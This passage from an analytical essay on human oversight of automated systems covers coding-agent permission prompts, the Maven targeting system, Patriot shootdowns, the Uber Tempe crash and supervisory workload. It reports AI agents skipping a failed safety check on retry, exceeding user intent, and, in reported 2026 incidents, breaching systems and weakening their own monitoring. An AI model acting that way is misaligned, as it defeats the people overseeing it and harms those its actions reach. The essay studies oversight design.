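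That test involved a model, and people may be harder or easier to mislead. Still, it suggests that a good prompt would contain the original request, the exact action, and an account of the consequences that doesn't come from the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. In the example, the software could work out that the command deletes 14 branches from the shared server and that three of them contain work with no other copy, which would give the developer a reason to say no.

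Many products let users allow an action once or allow all similar actions for the rest of the session or longer. Someone who picks the second option to get through a busy afternoon also approves commands she hasn't seen. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a product shouldn't treat it as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future.

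If the person approves, the software runs the command and the agent continues. The action that runs can differ from the one approved, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* notes in its review of earlier work. If the person refuses, the agent usually looks for another way to reach its goal, which may be no better. In another case from Anthropic's log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

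### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% in its earlier post on auto mode. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. A test of how carefully people review has to include commands they should reject.

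Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

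The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Stopping every command that either the testers or the check rejected would have caught 89.6% overall, barely more than the check alone. Commands that were hard for the check to recognise seem to have been hard for people as well, as with the X-ray cases on which physicians and an AI both did badly.

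Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more requests. However, each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the rates compare different people, and those who had answered 50 or more prompts may have differed in other ways. Fatigue also can't fully explain the low detection rate, since it was only about 17% even early in a session.

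The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at stake might look more closely, so 13.6% is not an estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands on real projects. The comparison also doesn't count false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check used in the comparison blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by the company's employees, but it missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far.

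Evidence from real work shows the same pattern. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is harder to interpret because users chose between the two modes themselves, so some of the gap may come from differences in the users and their work.

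Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted to change its default setting, which is a reason to look for outside evidence. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automated checking is better than constant requests for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

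Yan's experiment shows that people can do much better in other conditions. In it, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

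Yan's counts imply that the group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions. That was 20 percentage points lower than the group that approved each action (roughly 60%) and 14.5 points lower than the automated reviewer (roughly 54%). The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote, which postponed the decision. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group.

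A detection rate of 60% is far above 13.6%, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions should have been rejected. They had also just practised on examples of each kind of consequence. The Claude Code testers had to find a single bad command among many routine ones. People may therefore be fairly good at judging a short series of questionable actions but poor at spotting a rare bad one, though neither study tested this directly.

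On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. On October 22 it announced that most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would get the same default a week later. The published data cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check works on other tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

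### One dangerous action among 200

The rates from the Claude Code study can show what happens when a gate asks about fewer actions. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. If the developer reviews all 200, there is a one-in-four chance that the dangerous action is among the first 50, where she stops it 17% of the time. Otherwise she stops it 5% of the time. Overall, she catches it with probability

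0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 5% = 8%.

This is the most she could expect, because it assumes that her attention doesn't start to fall until the 50th prompt.

Now suppose a filter selects ten actions for her to review and includes the dangerous one 90% of the time. She stays within the early part of the session, so her chance of catching it is 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%.

| Arrangement | Dangerous action reaches the developer | Dangerous action stopped |
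|---|---|---|
| She reviews all 200 | Always | At most 8% of the time |
| She reviews the ten the filter selects | 90% of the time | 15% of the time |
| The filter blocks all ten itself | Never | 90% of the time |

Her chance of stopping the dangerous action nearly doubles, to 15%, when she reviews only a twentieth of the actions. At these rates, even a filter that missed half of the dangerous actions would be slightly better than showing her everything. But 15% is still poor, and the last row shows a drawback of letting her overrule the filter. When the filter holds back the dangerous action and she can release it, she does so 83% of the time.

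In return, she can release the nine harmless actions that the filter stopped by mistake. She might also pay more attention to ten actions with a warning than to ten ordinary prompts. If she stopped 60% of the dangerous actions the filter flagged, roughly the rate in Yan's experiment, the filtered review would catch 54% of all dangerous actions.

Coding products increasingly use the arrangement in the last row and turn to the person when it fails. In Claude Code, a blocked agent first looks for a safer approach, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The coding tool Cursor has a similar checker, which can open a script to see what it does before allowing it to run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7%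 of chats.

These checkers' errors suggest which questions a person should still answer. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its checker had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier work. The user knows what she meant, so asking about her intentions is a better use of her attention than asking her to inspect a command.

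Turan gives a general version of the argument. In his model, a reviewer is completely reliable for the first *C* requests, which is her capacity, and then gets worse with each further one. If *ℓ* is the number of requests so far, her reliability is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything up to the 25th request. The share she catches then falls by two percentage points with each request, until it levels off at 20% from the 65th. Turan applied this rule to 125 actions he had labelled by hand, and a language model scored the unclear ones for risk. He then varied the score required to send an action to the reviewer.

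| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to show her | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best setting for the gate shows enough actions to keep dangerous ones from going through unreviewed, but not so many that the reviewer misses them. If reviewers never tired, the optimal policy in Turan's tests would have been to show them almost everything, because he weighted the worst kind of miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. An organisation that sets its gate as if reviewers never tire will overload them.

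This result comes from a simulation and follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. Turan did not fit the curve to real people. The best shares are also high because two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous. Few actions are dangerous in ordinary work, so a gate there should probably show reviewers far fewer. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, while the Claude Code testers stopped only 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh.

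Reviewers may disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The pragmatic one called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Some apparent misses may therefore be differences in how much risk a person accepts, and a company that wants consistent approvals has to decide how much risk is acceptable before it asks anyone to approve actions.

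### Plans, single actions and other kinds of gate

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan is easier to judge because it comes once, before the work starts, and describes the goal and steps in ordinary language. A developer who would not notice a problem in a deletion command might well object to a plan that includes "delete old branches from the shared server".

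People may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but they rarely have that reason to reject a single command. The gap therefore doesn't mean that they are 13 times as good at finding errors in plans. Anthropic reports no test with dangerous steps planted in plans, so nobody knows how many a reader would catch.

Approving a plan also leaves some decisions to the agent, which chooses the actual commands later, often in response to problems that neither it nor the user foresaw. A plan to clean up old branches, for example, leaves the agent to decide which ones count as old, and it can go beyond what the user intended while staying within its permissions. Users can therefore set the agent's task and limits when they approve the plan, then approve separately the few actions that would be hard to undo, whether or not the plan included them.

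OpenAI matched the user's involvement to the level of risk in its web-browsing agent, Operator. The agent was designed to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. The user had to watch while it worked on sensitive sites, such as email, and it declined some high-risk tasks altogether. Microsoft has likewise argued for asking people to approve only uncertain or high-impact actions.

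Amazon's Bedrock Agents and the LangChain toolkit let the person change an action as well as approve or reject it. Bedrock offers a simple confirmation but can also return control to the person, who may change the details before anything happens. With LangChain, developers choose which tools need approval, and the reviewer can approve, edit or reject each action. The insurance adjuster could then correct the sum in a payment order without rejecting the whole order.

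### Approval at volume in war

Targeting officers face similar problems with far higher stakes. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that military personnel can plan a strike in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, and that the program condenses hours or days of work into minutes.

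On this description, Maven is an advisory design. But when a program both recommends a target and helps plan the strike, agreeing is much easier than investigating. The program can then become an approval gate in effect, as the adjuster's pre-filled payment form does.

With Maven's help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That first-day rate averages one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each. Fifty teams working around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on every target, and planners may have vetted many of them before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes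 will follow.

On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths. By November 26, 2026, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

Accounts differ on what caused the error. In March, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that it was probably a common human error and unlikely to have been caused by new technology. Semafor's sources also blamed people. Later reports attributed a larger role to the software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. O'Connor summarises press reports, based on statements from US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings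 and over-reliance on AI.

Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's model Claude worked alongside Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, although The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final call.

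Most of these statements could be true together. An outdated record could have led Maven to recommend the site while the software worked as Palantir intended, and an officer could then have approved the strike. The disagreement is about how much the officer's approval could have achieved, since the officer could have made the final decision with little information and no time to find out more.

On the evidence so far, a lack of information may have mattered as much as a lack of time. Semafor reports that public sources showed a school at the location, and that satellite images revealed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who had only the old information and did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt that it was a military target. According to the headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military also missed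 a note identifying one of its targets as a school. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County could resist faulty scores because they had the caller's account and the original records. An officer who sees only the record behind the recommendation could not do this, even with more time.

Overload and false assumptions also caused disasters before AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies how militaries already work.

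After the Minab strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI verification could help if it brings in new information, for example by comparing a target with current maps, as some targeting experts have proposed, but it would probably repeat the mistake if it draws on the same outdated database. Lewis puts more weight on assessing the results of a strike, because a military that doesn't do this can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

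## Watching a system that acts unless stopped

Under a monitoring design, a strike goes ahead if the officer does nothing, whereas a design that requires the officer's approval would at least delay it. The officer's right to stop the machine is useful only if there is time to use it.

### How long a veto takes

To stop a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose a response and carry it out. A veto can work only if

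noticing + understanding + choosing + intervening < time until the harm becomes irreversible,

where the clock starts when the first sign of trouble becomes visible to the person.

Harm often becomes unavoidable before it happens. Suppose a car is driving itself at 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, towards a pedestrian 100 metres ahead whom its software has not detected. The car will reach her in five seconds, but it needs about 29 metres to stop, so the driver has to brake within 3.6 seconds. A driver who is watching the road and reacts in 1.5 seconds stops in time. If the driver looks at a phone for the first 2.5 seconds and then takes the same 1.5 seconds to react, the car hits her at about 25 mph.

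A missile interceptor may give its operator 15 seconds to cancel a launch. If she needs two seconds to see the alert and one to press the button, she has 12 left to work out whether the target is a missile or a friendly aircraft. Twelve seconds is enough to read a symbol on a screen, but probably not to call headquarters. Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he had never heard anyone object to AI intercepting incoming missiles. He was less certain about an approaching plane, and asked how sure the system would have to be.

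How long a supervisor has to stop or undo a software agent's action depends on the action. An agent can delete a file faster than anyone can react, but if the system keeps deleted files for 30 days, the supervisor has 30 days to notice and restore it. If the agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, she has no time to intervene. She can therefore have a working veto over some of the agent's actions but not others.

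### How many machines one person can watch

Supervisors often watch several machines, which adds waiting to the time a veto takes. The usual estimate of how many one person can handle comes from research on robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define *neglect time* as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back up. The number of robots she can handle, or *fan-out*, is roughly

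neglect time / interaction time + 1.

With a neglect time of nine minutes and an interaction time of one minute, one person can manage ten robots. She spends a minute on each in turn and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

This works only if the robots need help one at a time. If three need it at once, the third waits two minutes, and if all ten do, the last waits nine. The table shows what happens if both times keep the same averages but vary randomly, as in a standard queueing model.

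| Machines | Chance that the person is busy when a machine needs help | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 39% | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 78% | 2 minutes |

A person watching ten machines has nothing to do 17% of the time, yet when one of them gets into trouble, she is usually busy with another. A two-minute wait does little harm if a robot stops until she gets to it, but it makes her veto useless if a drone is about to fire on the wrong target.

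*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as large as fan-out. This is compatible with the table, because an eleventh robot can use the person's idle time to get some work done, even if every robot then waits longer. So the team that gets the most work done may be far too large for someone whose job is to prevent accidents.

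In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) corrected the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time. If each machine in the example waits two minutes, the estimate falls from ten to 9/(1 + 2) + 1, or four. Waiting time includes time spent queuing and the time before the person realises that a machine needs help.

In one experiment, 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Delays averaged 264 seconds when supervisors didn't notice a problem, compared with 35 seconds when problems queued for their attention. In the busier sessions, unnoticed problems accounted for 72% of all waiting time. Including the delays reduced the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. A supervisor who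 is slow to notice problems may therefore gain little from a faster way to respond to them.

### Consent and exception

Human-factors researchers use the term *management by consent* for a system that needs a person's approval before it acts, and *management by exception* for one that acts unless the person monitoring it vetoes the action within a set time. Experiments comparing the two have produced mixed results.

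One of the four software versions in the drone experiment used a form of management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. With the other three, operators armed and fired the weapons themselves. The management-by-exception version had the smallest loss of estimated capacity, 36%.

It was less clear whether the veto prevented mistakes. Occasionally a message cancelled a target, and operators who missed the message could destroy something they were supposed to spare. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that this happened eight times, seven of them in the busier sessions. Operators with a veto made this mistake more often than those using two of the other three versions, even though the veto group did best on questions about the current situation.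 The difference was not statistically significant, and only three people used each version. None of the versions was strictly management by consent, because the computer never prepared a shot for the operator to approve.

In a 2002 study by Heath Ruff and colleagues, people supervising up to four simulated drones performed better and understood the situation better when they had to approve the computer's proposals than when they could only veto them. But Cummings and Mitchell note that a later study by the same group found no difference. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) tested a related arrangement with pilots, who responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found the target but left the weapon release to them than when it did everything.

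Requiring consent doesn't guarantee that people will check. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment by Robert Dunlap in which operators had to accept or reject attack plans for groups of drones. The plans were usually right, and operators got used to accepting them automatically, so they attacked more objects that were not targets. In earlier work on software for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, Cummings had also found that people were likely to approve the computer's recommendations even when it was unreliable.

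The Tomahawk research also suggests that one person can supervise many machines without giving up consent. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared how many vehicles one person could control in several simulations. The maximum was one or two when people handled most of the navigation or targeting, and four or five when software helped with both. The highest number was 12, in a Tomahawk study by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, where the missiles flew and navigated by themselves but the operator still had to approve changes of target. Automating the routine work may therefore free enough attention for a person to keep making the most important decisions.

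The military essay *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, published by JAPCC, recommends requiring a person's consent before the system acts, except when there is almost no time. This fits the time condition, but it leaves the person with a veto in the situations where she is least able to use it.

### When the automation fails

More automation can help while it works and hurt when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the versions of the automation within each experiment, counting those that did not differ significantly as tied. They calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between the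 degree of automation and each outcome.

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

All the correlations were statistically significant except the one with workload, which fell just short. They measure how consistently each outcome changed as automation increased, but not how large the change was.

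The trade-off looked sharper in six experiments comparing software that only analyses information with software that also helps choose an action. More automation correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) but worse performance after a failure (−0.90). Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is going on, so they recommend keeping people involved in the choice wherever they may have to take over.

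That second correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. If it holds, it is also a problem for advisory designs, because a program that recommends an action helps choose it even if a person carries it out. An adjuster who has followed a program's recommendations for a year may struggle when it breaks down, even though she sent every payment herself.

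Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform there. The results are better evidence that the trade-off exists than of its size in a control room or cockpit.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine ballistic missiles. According to an official summary reported by Fox News, they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Those two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 engagements, a rate that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

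Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* reports that the battery's crew, who had about a minute to complete the engagement, checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received none and fired in self-defence. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died.

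The defence minister, Ivor Caplin (2004), told Parliament that misidentification was the immediate cause but that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. FlightGlobal reports that the British investigation also blamed the criteria for classifying targets, the rules for opening fire and the crew's training.

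In a minute, the crew could notice the symbol on the screen and fire, but they had little information with which to question it. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. Waiting could have killed the crew, though, if the missile had been real.

Accounts differ on how much the Patriot system did by itself. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues say that the Patriots fired unless an operator vetoed the engagement within about 15 seconds. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado. If so, requiring the crew's approval would not have saved the aircraft, because they believed the computer's output.

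On April 2, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* and killed its pilot, Nathan White, The Register (2004) reports. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing found that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had declined.

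The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in a report that remains largely classified. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded in its public summary that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets.

The Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but most of what flew over Iraq and Kuwait was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war. If each had passed a Patriot battery once, and the computer had misclassified only one in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. A crew that had learned to trust the computer in exercises full of enemy missiles would have had little reason to expect so many of its alarms to be false.

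### The crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

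| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, but the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software keeps changing its classification and doesn't predict that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds back its response for one second |
| About 1 second | The operator looks back at the road |
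| 0.2 seconds | The software sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had programmed the one-second delay to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to confirm the danger or the operator was supposed to take over, but she got no alert until the second had passed. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving. The operator therefore had to notice the danger herself, and she had been looking at her phone.

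The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's safety culture. A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, leaving one person to stay alert through hours of mostly uneventful driving. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

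### Driver monitoring and remote assistance

Many cars on sale can steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which works this way. In most of the crashes NHTSA analysed, the driver did not brake or steer to avoid the hazard. It identified 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, which gave the driver time to act. In 19 of those, it had been visible for at least ten seconds.

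Carmakers increasingly use cameras to check whether drivers are looking at the road. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, first rated the safeguards in 14 partly automated systems in March 2024, it found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. European Union rules extended a requirement for distraction warnings to all new cars in July 2026.

Partial automation doesn't affect all drivers in the same way. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more, while others had conflicting results on whether automation changed drivers' mental workload. A camera can check only part of the time condition, because it can detect that a driver is looking away but not whether a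 driver who is looking ahead understands that the car is about to make a mistake.

Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver. When the software is unsure about a situation, such as whether a row of cones closes a lane, the car can send a question to a remote worker. The worker looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a route. The software takes this into account but still does the driving. This is close to an advisory design with the roles reversed, because the person advises the machine.

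One worker can help many cars this way. In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were on the road and each answer took 30 seconds, then by the fan-out formula each car would have to drive for at least 21 minutes between questions. Waymo doesn't rely on its remote workers to prevent crashes, and nobody could watch 43 cars closely enough to do so. When a car can wait safely at the roadside, the workers also have more time to answer than a driver has to brake.

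The arrangement can still fail when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat these junctions as four-way stops, but sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm this. The company said a surge of requests delayed the answers and added to congestion. The workload became too large because the same event affected all the cars, whereas the fan-out formula assumes they run into trouble independently.

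Remote assistance also depends on the software recognising that it needs help and on the car having somewhere safe to wait. Both are harder to guarantee on a freeway. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

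Waymo's cars continued to drive on city streets. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that figure is about right, the cars can have a good overall safety record without a person ready to take over at any moment. Regulators and the company can still withdraw the cars from a type of road, but this protects future passengers and comes too late for anyone in a car already making a mistake.

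### Agents whose actions come to light later

The supervisor of a software agent may not learn about an action until long after it happened. In 2026, OpenAI's agents made thousands of posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts and published their findings on September 4. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports over 15,000 edits, beginning in mid-May.

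OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. According to Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. The agents were posting by mid-May, 16 weeks before the researchers' report. If "weeks" meant ten at most, the agents had been posting for at least six weeks before those employees knew. Most of the delay seems to have been in noticing the posts, since anyone who looked would have found it hard to mistake 17,000 new posts on an almost abandoned wiki for normal activity.

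A company may learn of an incident well before it discloses it. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the technical reports that OpenAI and two independent research firms published on August 26. Investigating an attack takes time, so the publication date is weak evidence of when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents. OpenAI told Engadget that it had not disclosed the wiki incident because the incident was similar to others it had already shared. It has since promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

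The people an agent affects may wait even longer to find out what it did. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June. In October it also disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

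A supervisor who learns of actions this late can veto them only by undoing them. If she usually hears about a deleted database after three weeks, a system that keeps backups for 30 days leaves her nine days to restore it. If the system keeps backups for only seven days, the backup is gone before she hears about the deletion. Backups don't help once an agent has copied private medical records to someone else's computer, so a person can control that kind of action only beforehand, by deciding whether to approve it or by denying the agent access to the records.

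## How relying on advice changes effort and skill

Someone who has time to stop a machine must also be paying attention and know enough to recognise a mistake. Relying on the machine can weaken both. An insurance adjuster may put less effort into a claim because a program has already assessed it. After several years of this, she may also be less able to assess claims by herself. She can start trying harder as soon as she has a reason to, but she would need practice to regain the skill. A record of the errors she missed doesn't show whether she lacked effort or skill.

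### Why a better machine can reduce effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority to a principal who has both an employee and an AI. Suppose the principal is an insurer, the employee is a claims adjuster and the AI is a program that assesses claims. The insurer first gives the final say to either the adjuster or the program. The adjuster then decides how hard to study the claim. The one without the final say can report what it has learned, and the other picks the settlement.

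The insurer's favourite settlement is worth *B* to the insurer. The program finds it with probability *E* and otherwise finds nothing. With probability *e*, the adjuster learns what every settlement is worth. The effort places a burden *g*(*e*) on her, which rises more steeply the harder she tries. Her interests differ somewhat from the insurer's. Her own favourite settlement is worth *b* to her and *αB* to the insurer, while the insurer's favourite is worth only *βb* to her. Both *α* and *β* are above zero and at most one.

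If the adjuster has the final say, she picks her favourite when she has learned enough to find it, and accepts the program's choice when she hasn't. The insurer then expects

*e·αB* + (1 − *e*)·*E·B*.

If the program has the final say, her work counts only when the program finds nothing, and the insurer expects

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·αB*.

She increases her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it gains her. If *g*′(*e*) is the cost of that little extra, she stops where

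*g*′(*e*) = (1 − *βE*)·*b* with the final say, or

*g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)·*b* without it.

Both right-hand sides shrink as *E* rises, so a more reliable program makes her try less under either arrangement. Unless her interests match the insurer's exactly, her effort falls further when the program makes the final decision, because she can no longer replace its choice with one she prefers. Athey and colleagues compare this to falling asleep at the wheel.

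For example, let *B* be $100, *α* 0.9, *b* $80 and *β* 0.5, and let effort cost the adjuster $50 times *e*².

| Program's reliability (*E*) | Adjuster's effort (*e*) if she has the final say | Insurer expects | Adjuster's effort (*e*) if the program has it | Insurer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 80% | $72.00 | – | – |
| 25% | 70% | $70.50 | 60% | $65.50 |
| 50% | 60% | $74.00 | 40% | $68.00 |
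| 75% | 50% | $82.50 | 20% | $79.50 |
| 90% | 44% | $90.00 | 8% | $90.72 |

A program that works half the time improves the insurer's result if the adjuster keeps the final say, and worsens it if she loses it. The insurer doesn't leave her the final say because she chooses better. Her favourite settlement is worth $10 less to it than the program's. It does so because she works harder when her choice will stand. Only when the program's reliability exceeds 87.5% does the insurer do better by letting it decide. (A shortcut printed in the paper implies that, with costs of this shape, the program should always have the final say. That doesn't follow from the paper's own payoffs.)

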